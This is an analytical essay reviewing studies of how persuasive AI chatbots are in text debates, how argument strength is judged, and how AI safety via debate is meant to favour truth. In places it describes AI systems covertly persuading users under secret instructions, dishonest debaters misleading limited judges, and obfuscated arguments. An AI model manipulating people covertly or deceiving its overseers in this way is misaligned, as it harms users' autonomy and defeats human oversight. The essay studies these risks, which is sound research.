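A skilled person arguing by text chat is a harder test for AI than a campaign video, because the person can answer questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. The researchers publicly registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

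In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten UK policy positions and then entered a text chat. Software matched them with a human persuader, a persuasive AI or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a machine or what its purpose was. That may have helped the AI, since disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026).

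The first human persuaders were ordinary online workers. To find better ones, the researchers held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 continental champions. A third group of experts came from a British fundraising firm, where the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

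The debaters had time to prepare and a financial incentive to do well. They voted on which ten policy positions everyone would argue about, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuader in the group would win £1,000, and each debater earned about £8.50 per conversation, depending on how they did relative to the AI. The canvassers received £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes.

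| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the first two experiments, the researchers estimated a separate effect for every human persuader, and the largest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The AI was also more persuasive on all ten issues. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the human groups.

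### Why the AI won

The researchers then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

This led the debaters to write 19 percent more words per message and make 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

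The debaters trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards. (The 4.6 in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it pools the AI's results from three experiments.) The debaters' own effect rose by only one point, so about half of the narrowing seems to have come from the AI doing slightly worse the second time.

The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when it wrote shorter messages and sent them more slowly. In the first experiment, a human debater's message averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. This version's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7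 points.

The slowed AI still had one advantage, which was that its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7. Multiplying turns by words per message gives roughly 350 words per conversation for the slowed AI and 280 for the debaters, compared with about 1,900 for the AI at full speed. The slowed AI only matched the debaters, even though it wrote about a quarter more text.

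This suggests that the AI wins because it says more, not because it argues more skilfully than a champion. The fact-checking supports this. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across all the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

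When the AI slowed down, participants rated its arguments as much weaker and said they had learned much less. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much, and they found the AI more human-like.

More claims might persuade more people for several reasons. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. The experiments can't separate these explanations, or show whether length or speed mattered more, because slowing the AI changed both at once.

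Some of the gap in speed came from the rules of the chat, which the researchers acknowledge may have slowed the human persuaders down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep persuaders from using AI-written text, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in a well-researched paragraph as fast as any chatbot. The researchers also note that people might do better or worse in speech or face to face, and that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts.

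### How long the effect lasts

Most of these numbers measure people's views minutes after a conversation. Follow-up surveys show that the effect shrinks over time. In the Science study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that an older Claude model increased support for the in-state tuition policy. The increase was about 13 points at first and 5 points five weeks later.

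The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with expert humans. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

So most of the change disappears, but the effect of human persuaders faded at least as much, so this isn't a weakness specific to AI. The small change that remains is evidence that some participants were sincere, because those who had only said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear would have had little reason to keep saying it months later.

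### Who would listen without being paid

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part in a study and were paid for their time, but a political campaign has to find its own audience. Chen and colleagues tried to do this by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering a dollar to anyone who talked to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, fewer than 1% had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages.

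From such trials, the researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption that chatbots would work as well in real life as in their experiment, while adverts would work only one percent as well.

One percent was the lowest answer from the 12 experts asked about the adverts, and the median was 14 percent. Using the median, the same calculation gives about $7 per voter for adverts, which would make chatbots the more expensive option.

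Campaigns could avoid the recruitment problem by persuading people through chatbots they already use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service to test this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited registered voters in three US states, gave them four weeks to get used to the service and randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

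One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do this only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per session. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but people in one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

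Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1 percent of the votes and the open conversation about 21 percent.

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service to encourage such conversations, but 40 percent of the group still never saw a mention. Politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections and voting made up about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026,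 and politics and social issues more broadly made up under 6 percent. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so even a small percentage is a lot of conversations.

The rarity of persuasive conversations explains only part of the result. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of having at least one by 51 percentage points. If those conversations produced the whole effect of 0.034 standard deviations, the effect on each person who had one was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The mentions of basic income were short, typically 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation.

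Timing also made the difference look larger. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the other group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. For people whose chats had offered a chance to raise the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimate was 0.099. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this estimate as causal, because these people may differ from the rest in other ways.

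People in the hidden-persuasion group were also a little more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, which probably made persuasion easier. They would expect smaller effects in a prominent election. The evidence on elections is mixed. Smithsonian magazine describes an experiment in which chatbots moved ratings of US presidential candidates by a little over two points. The average shift was about ten points in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections.

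An AI debater argues openly rather than slipping remarks into conversations about household budgets, so the effect of the open conversation is the better guide to how well it could change people's minds once they are listening. The field experiment mainly shows that people seldom start listening on their own.

### Donations and petitions

Even an attentive listener might agree with a chatbot in a survey and then not act on it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

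Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

Chatbots can also persuade people to sign petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask nearly 15,000 people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Talking to a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

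These results make it hard to dismiss the attitude changes as polite survey answers. But signing a petition doesn't always mean that someone has changed their mind. The chatbots increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, while most of the attitude change was among people who didn't.

The best methods for changing attitudes also differed from the best methods for getting signatures. Instructing the chatbot to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but the worst of eight for getting signatures. In each experiment, how far a version of the chatbot changed people's attitudes had no detectable relationship to how many signatures it produced. A debater that is better at changing people's minds may therefore not be better at getting them to act.

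The donation and petition experiments also took place in paid studies, so they don't show that people would seek out such conversations. They do weaken the objection that persuasion fades, because the charity keeps the money and the signature stays on the petition even if the person later loses interest. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the donation participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

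The first premise, that the system persuades people, is therefore well supported for written conversations with people who have agreed to listen, as judges and debate audiences usually have. But most debate formats give both sides equal time or space, which removes the advantage in length and speed that put the AI ahead of the champions. Without that advantage, the best evidence is that it persuades about as well as a coached elite debater, which is still enough for the premise to hold.

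## Whether persuasive arguments are also strong arguments

The second premise of the argument for trust is that an AI debater persuades people because its arguments are strong. The persuasion trials give some reason to doubt this, because the number of claims a persuader made predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. But those trials measured how much people's views changed, and did not test how well the arguments would hold up against a determined opponent.

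### Strength, validity and truth

A strong argument, one that holds up against objections, may still persuade nobody. A doctor may show a smoker decades of data on lung cancer and fail to convince him that smoking is dangerous. A story about a great-uncle who smoked until he was ninety may persuade the same man that it is safe, though it is very weak evidence.

Validity is a narrower idea from logic. An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, but it's a bad argument because not all birds can fly. Most good everyday arguments aren't valid. If a café has opened every Monday for ten years, that is a strong reason to expect it to open next Monday, but not a guarantee.

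Strength doesn't guarantee truth either. If a burst pipe closes the café that Monday, a strong argument will have led to a false conclusion. A weak argument can also have a true conclusion, as when someone correctly predicts rain from a horoscope.

So neither an audience poll nor an answer key can directly measure an argument's strength. To measure it, researchers need a way to decide whether a claim withstands the objections to it.

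### Prakken's rules for persuasion dialogues

Computer scientists and philosophers have written rules for this, which treat an argument between two people as a kind of game. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, reviewed the main versions and listed six common moves:

- **Claim:** assert a statement.
- **Why:** challenge a statement and ask for reasons.
- **Since:** give reasons for a statement.
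- **Concede:** accept a statement.
- **Retract:** withdraw a statement.
- **Question:** ask whether the other person thinks a statement is true.

Each player also has a list of commitments, which are the statements that player has publicly accepted. Claiming a statement, conceding it or giving it as a reason adds it to the speaker's list. Retracting a statement removes it, and asking why leaves the lists unchanged. Players don't have to believe the statements they are committed to. Prakken gives the example of a defendant who maintains his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty.

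Suppose Ana and Ben debate the motion "The city should make its buses free".

| Move | Ana's commitments | Ben's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana claims that the buses should be free. | Buses should be free | None |
| 2. Ben asks why. | Buses should be free | None |
| 3. Ana says they should, since free buses would reduce traffic. | Buses should be free; free buses would reduce traffic | None |
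| 4. Ben concedes that free buses would reduce traffic. | Buses should be free; free buses would reduce traffic | Free buses would reduce traffic |
| 5. Ben says they should not be free, since the city would have to cut routes to pay for it. | Buses should be free; free buses would reduce traffic | Free buses would reduce traffic; buses should not be free; the city would have to cut routes |
| 6. Ana retracts her claim that the buses should be free. | Free buses would reduce traffic | Free buses would reduce traffic; buses should not be free; the city would have to cut routes |

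Ana loses at move 6. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the person defending the motion loses by retracting it, and the opponent loses by conceding it. Ben's concession at move 4 did him no harm because it was only about traffic.

Ana lost because she gave up. Ben never supported his claim about the routes, and she could have asked him why the city couldn't find the money elsewhere. She could even have answered every reason with another "why", which Prakken notes that many versions of the rules allow to go on forever. The result therefore depends partly on how well people argue and partly on how willing they are to give in.

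### The PERSUASIO debates

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) used these rules in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* to compare how persuasive debaters seem with how well they do in the game. They ran 192 debates on PERSUASIO, a platform they built: 144 between two AI debaters, 36 between a human and an AI, and 12 between two humans.

The humans were 13 computer science undergraduates at the University of Liverpool. The AI debaters were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions. In the simplest version, the model wrote its own replies. In the multi-agent version, separate agents drafted replies for each move the rules allowed, and another agent picked the most persuasive ones. The retrieval version also searched a collection of political arguments for examples and used them to write itself a persona with values, a way of talking and a list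 of "emotional triggers".

Every debate was about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, with one speaker arguing from the left and the other from the right. The students did not know whether they were facing a person or a machine. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. If neither happened within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a human took part, the debate was a draw.

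To measure persuasiveness, the researchers showed online participants pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates. They compared two speakers from the same political side and chose the one with the more persuasive arguments, or called it a tie. Seven participants judged each of 1,386 pairs, for a total of 9,702 judgements.

The researchers turned both sets of results into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every debater i a strength θᵢ and uses the strengths to predict who beats whom:

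P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Suppose Ana has a strength of 1.2, Ben 0.4 and a third debater, Cleo, 0. The formula predicts that Ana would beat Ben 69 percent of the time, Ben would beat Cleo 60 percent of the time, and Ana would beat Cleo 77 percent of the time, even if Ana and Cleo have never met. This is useful here because many pairs of debaters never faced each other. But the formula assumes that a debater is equally strong against every kind of opponent.

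The nine AI debaters took the top nine places for persuasiveness. In the ranking based on debate results, which Robinson and colleagues call the logical ranking, a student came first. They write that humans held six of the top ten places, but their table lists only five, in places 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The AI debaters ranked as follows, out of 22:

| AI debater | Place for persuasiveness | Place in the logical ranking |
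|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, multi-agent | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-4o, retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, simple | 9 | 12 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent | 4 | 3 |
| Grok 3, retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium, simple | 8 | 2 |
| Mistral Medium, multi-agent | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, retrieval | 6 | 5 |

For all three models, the retrieval version was more persuasive than the simple version but came lower in the logical ranking. This is the study's best evidence that a more persuasive argument can be logically weaker, since the underlying model is the same in each comparison. The result also fits how the researchers built the retrieval versions. They instructed the agent that picked the opening claim to consider tone, clarity, emotional impact, word choice and whether the claim called for action, none of which has much to do with whether the claim is well supported.

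The comparison between humans and machines is less convincing. Robinson and colleagues write that the models "fall sharply in logical ranking" while humans show the opposite pattern, but the AI debaters mostly did better than the students on the logical measure too, just by less. All nine AI debaters are in the top 14, and their average place is 8th, compared with about 14th for the students. If each AI debater is paired with each student, the AI ranks higher in 90 of the 117 pairs.

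Within each group, the persuasiveness ranking does not predict the logical ranking. The two rankings agree on the order of half of the 78 pairs of students, as expected by chance, and on only 14 of the 36 pairs of AI debaters. Sounding persuasive may have little to do with arguing well, or the logical ranking may be mostly noise.

The ranking could well be noisy because there were so few debates. The students filled 60 places in the human debates, an average of fewer than five each. One or two lucky results could move any student, including the one who came first, a long way up the ranking. The simple version of Mistral Medium, which came second, never debated a human.

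### Stubbornness and the need for a referee

A larger problem is that the logical ranking relied on each AI debater to judge whether it had lost. There was no referee, and a debater lost only by conceding or retracting. Robinson and colleagues chose this design because they thought it was closest to how people debate, where someone recognises that their own position has failed.

This could reward stubbornness. A debater that never concedes can't lose, however bad its arguments are, and one that honestly admits a good point may lose for it. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may concede too easily and others too rarely. Hugging Face's *Letting Large Models Debate* (2024) describes a competition run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in which some models agreed with their opponents when they should have been arguing.

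The design of the multi-agent and retrieval versions makes it hard to know which way the bias went. Their instructions ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves, which should have made them less likely to do either. However, they also drafted three possible concessions whenever the rules allowed one, so they had more opportunities to concede by mistake. The retrieval versions may have dropped in the logical ranking for this reason rather than because they reasoned worse.

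The software's models also made mistakes in recognising moves, labelling only about two-thirds of 60 test sentences correctly. Many of the errors were mix-ups between "why" and "question", which don't decide who wins, so they probably did less harm than the lack of a referee.

The persuasiveness ranking is more reliable, even though the people who produced it often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.188, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But each debater's place came from 882 judgements, and an average of that many can be stable even when individuals differ. People on the left and right produced nearly the same ranking, and so did men and women.

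The study is also limited because all the debates were on one topic, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and some students said they weren't familiar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions. Robinson and colleagues describe it as exploratory and did not test whether the gap between the rankings could be due to chance.

They suggest repeating the comparison with an independent adjudicator. Prakken had already described a way to decide who is ahead without waiting for anyone to concede. A move is "in" if nobody has attacked it or if every attack on it is "out". Otherwise, it is out. The person defending the motion is ahead when the opening claim is in.

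After move 5 of the bus debate, Ben's argument about the routes is in because nobody has answered it. That puts Ana's traffic argument out. Ben's "why" at move 2 now has no successful answer, so it is in, and Ana's opening claim is out. Ben is ahead, whether or not Ana admits it. If Ana then asks at move 6 why the city would have to cut routes, her challenge is in. That puts Ben's argument out and brings her traffic argument and opening claim back in, so she is ahead until Ben answers.

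Under this rule, a debater can't save a failed argument just by refusing to concede. But Ana could still ask "why" forever, which Prakken calls "filibustering". One remedy he had explored was to let a third party shift the burden of proof, so that someone who kept challenging a claim had to give a reason for thinking it false.

An adjudicator would also need to decide whether the answers are good. The in-and-out rule can show that Ben's claim about the routes has gone unchallenged, but someone has to check the city's budget to find out whether it is true. For an AI debater that makes dozens of claims per conversation, this checking would be most of the work.

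### How independent raters score machine arguments

In two other studies, outsiders scored the debates, so a debater could not win simply by refusing to concede. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, debated 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each of the 100 six-turn debates without knowing who the debaters were.

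The model won 51.2 percent of the time and had the sixth-highest average score of the 21 debaters. Raters generally scored the model higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality. It did about as well as the humans on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality.

These results suggest that the machine's advantage is in presentation, but not that its arguments are weaker than those of experienced people. However, raters score evidence by how good it seems, so an invented statistic can score highly.

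de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, asked for more detailed judgements. They collected 51 debates. In 10, a person debated ChatGPT. In 28, a person debated GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions based on a set of dialogue rules similar to the ones Prakken reviewed. The remaining 13 were between two models. None of the people were professional debaters, and they chose their own topics, from whether cats are better than dogs to whether cannabis should be legal in the UK.

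GPT-4 Turbo was annoying to debate when it followed the original rules too closely, because it sometimes questioned everything its opponent said. The researchers had to limit its questions and tell it when to concede. After these changes, 10 of its 28 human opponents conceded, compared with 1 of ChatGPT's 10. But only 11 percent of its opponents said afterwards that they had changed their position, so most of those who conceded seem to have done so as part of the game, without being persuaded.

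Five professional annotators then read the transcripts without knowing that some of the speakers were machines. For each argument, they recorded whether the speaker gave reasons, whether those reasons were relevant and consistent, whether they made the conclusion more likely, and whether the speaker addressed any counterarguments. They also scored each argument and chose a winner for each debate.

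In the debates between humans and machines, the annotators rated 51 percent of the machines' arguments as particularly good, compared with 31 percent of the humans'. This is some of the best evidence for the second premise, because the annotators examined the reasons closely without knowing which came from a machine. But the human arguments came from amateurs typing on the spot.

The annotators agreed much more about the arguments (weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.86) than about who had won (0.41). This suggests that people can assess argumentative strength fairly consistently when they break a debate into its arguments, and that an overall verdict is a poor substitute for doing so.

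De Wynter and Yuan also made audio versions of the debates and played them to 15 listeners. Five did not know that AI was involved, five knew that at least one speaker was an AI but not which, and five knew which speakers were AIs. The first group reported changing their position 62 percent of the time, compared with about 34 and 35 percent in the other two groups.

All three groups heard the same words in the same voices, so the arguments were equally strong in each. If the difference between the groups is real, much of what persuaded people was unrelated to the strength of the arguments. But each group had only five listeners, so a few unusually persuadable people could easily have caused the difference.

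### Language models as judges of debates

Having people analyze debates in detail is slow and expensive. If language models could do it reliably, they could independently judge thousands of debates. Researchers already use them to pick winners. The evaluation of DeepDebater, for example, used Gemini.

De Wynter and Yuan tested this by giving four models the same task as their annotators. On some questions, a model matched the annotators' answers up to 81 percent of the time. But agreement corrected for chance was never above 0.6 and was sometimes zero, because the models tended to repeat the same label.

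The models' verdicts didn't always match their own scores. On average, the models named the player with more points as the winner only 55 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the human annotators. DeepSeek R1 did so only 35 percent of the time. The humans called 24 percent of the debates draws, while the models hardly ever did.

De Wynter and Yuan concluded that the models did not understand debates that they could win. However, the judges were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1, while the debaters were ChatGPT, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4. The researchers sensibly separated them so that no model would score its own text, but they therefore never tested whether a debater understood its own debate. A model may also understand an argument and still use a five-point scale differently from a human annotator. In the summary of their revised version, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) wrote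 more cautiously that models are "unable to show comprehension" of features such as argument quality.

Model judges struggle partly because debates are long. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *Debatrix* by having the model read one speech at a time. It writes notes on each speech and reads each new speech together with its earlier notes. It does this separately for arguments, sources and language, and in formal competitions also for how well the teams answer each other. At the end, it combines all the notes into a verdict.

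Debatrix was tested on 22 four-team debates from major university competitions. GPT-4, reading each debate in one go, picked a winning team 35 percent of the time. Debatrix picked a winning team 52 percent of the time, even though it ran on a weaker model.

This improvement looks large because GPT-4 did worse than chance. Two teams won in 16 of the 22 debates, and Liang and colleagues counted either as correct, so random guessing would be right 43 percent of the time. Debatrix was right in only about two more debates than random guessing would get right. Always naming the Opening Opposition team, which won 16 times, would have been right 73 percent of the time.

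Liang and colleagues also used 100 shorter debates from a website where users vote for the winner. They scored a win for one side as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win for the other side as 1. Debatrix's typical error was 0.42 and GPT-4's was 0.47, while calling every debate a tie would give an error of 0.48. Reading a debate speech by speech seems to help, but both systems are far less accurate than an adjudicator would need to be.

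Later benchmarks offer harder tests. *DebateBench* (2025) contains 256 speeches from 32 debates, with scores from the official adjudicators. A model has to predict each speech's score and rank the speakers and teams. shippy's *DebateFlow*, an open-source benchmark, has models judge four-turn debates instead of single texts. This matters because a judge can't tell from a single speech whether an argument holds up against a reply.

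Other benchmarks use debates between models to find out which model is better, so the judge's preferences affect the result. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024), the judge's instructions list factual accuracy and logical consistency alongside clarity, conciseness and persuasiveness, and the judge names a single winner. That verdict doesn't show whether the winner reasoned better or wrote better. The paper argues that the game is fair however weak the judge is, because it is symmetrical. Symmetry rules out an advantage for one side of the debate, but a judge that prefers polished writing will still favour the model that writes that way, whichever side it is on.

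The Beijing competition tried to deal with this by combining audience votes with reviews by debate experts, who assessed logic and depth of argument as well as expression. Its organisers warned that people who vote often favour a model's style or format over its content.

Measuring judges properly is still a problem with newer models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges, including the leading models of April 2026, on about 541,000 judgements. Judges are usually scored by the share of their answers that match the correct ones. The study found that this score consistently overstates their ability because it ignores chance. If 80 percent of arguments are good, a judge that calls every argument good will be right 80 percent of the time, even if it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. The tests covered general AI answers, not debates, where judging may well be harder.

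Models are also poor at predicting which arguments will change people's minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements with what had persuaded people and found only slight agreement, even for the strongest model tested. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and staying close to the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement.

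A model that ignores emotional appeals might judge the strength of an argument better than a human audience would. But signs of credibility can mislead a model too. A judge that rewards references without opening them would have given a high score to the opioid summary that Russell described, though none of its references supported it.

The second premise therefore remains unproven. Independent raters have found machine arguments about as good as those of experienced debaters, so there is little reason to think that AI debaters persuade people with unusually bad arguments. But no study has yet had a referee check both the reasoning and the facts in current models' arguments. Until one does, a debater's success with an audience is weak evidence that its arguments are strong.

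## When a contest between two debaters favours the truth

A persuasive argument may be weak, but in a debate the opponent has a reason to point out the weakness. The third premise of the argument for trust is that this gives the side arguing for the truth an advantage when both debaters are skilled.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues illustrate their debating game with the question of where to go on holiday. Suppose Ana answers "Alaska" and Ben answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Ben. Ana then says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Ben replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more that could change the judge's mind.

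The judge hears a lot about passports but never learns about the beaches. Irving and colleagues argue that this can be enough to reach the right decision if both debaters are good, because Ana would have raised a more serious objection to Bali if there were one. They compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play the board game Go. The amateur can't assess the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

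Neither debater has to lie in this game, because they choose their own answers and may choose the same one. A debater can also win by refuting a single point, whereas competitive debaters lose marks if they leave any of the other side's points unanswered.

Irving and colleagues designed the debate game to train models. A developer would have a model debate itself many times and adjust it towards whatever wins. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the model should learn to give true answers, and it could then answer questions without a debate.

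### How much a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues support their idea with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. They replace the human judge with a program H that can do only a limited amount of checking. (Its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.)

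Working alone, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. With one adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. With two opposing debaters and enough turns, it can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long the computer takes. In symbols, Ana can win on question q if

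∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

This means Ana can make a statement x₀ such that, whatever Ben replies (x₁), she has a reply (x₂), and so on, until H accepts her side.

One example is counting prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Ana claims there are seven.

1. Ana says that four of them are below 8 and three are between 8 and 15. Ben disputes the three.
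2. Ana says that one is between 8 and 11 and two are between 12 and 15. Ben disputes the two.
3. Ana says that one is either 12 or 13 and the other is either 14 or 15. Ben disputes the second of these.
4. Ana says that it is 15. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Ben wins.

Each step halves the range, so the same method could settle a claim about the first billion numbers in 30 steps. The judge only has to add up Ana's figures and check one number at the end.

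The proof makes the strong assumptions that both debaters play perfectly, the judge never makes a mistake in the small amount of checking it does, and the debate can have as many turns as the problem needs. Ben also has to know which half contains the false count, and the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power to find out. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real models and human judges.

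In one small experiment, researchers had an image-recognition program identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the program was right 59.4 percent of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit, one of them falsely, and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The program sided with the honest debater on 88.9 percent of the images, even though the researchers let the liar use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best.

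When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4 percent of the time. Much of the advantage of honesty therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit.

### Judges who can take in only a few facts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) examines when the truth wins, using the "feature debate", a more general model inspired by the pixel game. In this model, the world is a list of facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each debater reveals one fact in each of N rounds. The debaters don't lie about the facts, because the judge could check a disputed one and penalise the liar.

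The judge starts with sensible expectations and updates them correctly after each fact, but will consider only 2N facts. The judge also doesn't account for the debaters choosing facts that suit them. The true answer is the one the judge would reach after learning every relevant fact.

Suppose the question is whether free buses reduced traffic in a particular town, and the judge starts out thinking that yes and no are equally likely. Ana argues for yes. She has traffic counts from ten streets, each of them twice as likely if traffic fell as if it didn't. Ben argues for no. He has only three pieces of evidence, but each is five times as likely if traffic didn't fall. If all the evidence is independent, the judge's odds in favour of yes are

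odds = 2^a ÷ 5^b

where a is the number of Ana's facts that the judge has heard and b is the number of Ben's.

In a ten-round debate, the judge hears all the evidence, and Ben spends his last seven turns on irrelevant facts. The odds that traffic fell are 2¹⁰ ÷ 5³ = 1,024 ÷ 125, or about 8.2 to 1, so the judge ends up 89 percent sure that it did. That is the correct conclusion from the evidence, and Ana wins.

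In a three-round debate, the judge hears three facts from each side. The odds that traffic fell are 2³ ÷ 5³ = 8 ÷ 125, so the judge is only 6 percent sure that it did. Ben wins easily, even though nobody has lied and the judge has made no mistake with the facts provided. Ana would need seven rounds to bring the judge just past 50 percent.

Kovařík and Carey prove that the truth always wins a debate of N rounds if the answer depends on no more than N facts, because the honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If the answer depends on one more fact, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a building project has all four permits it needs, but the judge expects any given application to fail. After three rounds, the project's defender has shown three permits, and the judge still expects the fourth to be missing.

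On some questions, a dishonest debater can waste the honest one's time. The dishonest debater reveals a fact that looks like a serious problem, and the honest debater has to use one or more turns to reveal the facts that explain it away. If this continues until the debate ends, the judge never hears the main case.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that if changing who speaks last makes a large difference to the result, the debate probably does not favour the truth. But a debate can pass this test and still give the wrong answer, as the three-round debate does in the bus example, where the order of speaking makes no difference.

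The model leaves out general claims, which real debaters make all the time. Ana could say that traffic fell on most streets, and the judge would not have to hear about each one. Kovařík and Carey expect such claims to make debates more efficient, because the opponent can challenge a false one. However, the opponent first has to find out what is wrong with it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

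Sometimes a debater makes an obfuscated argument, splitting a false claim into many smaller ones, and neither side can tell which of them is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) use large numbers to illustrate the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

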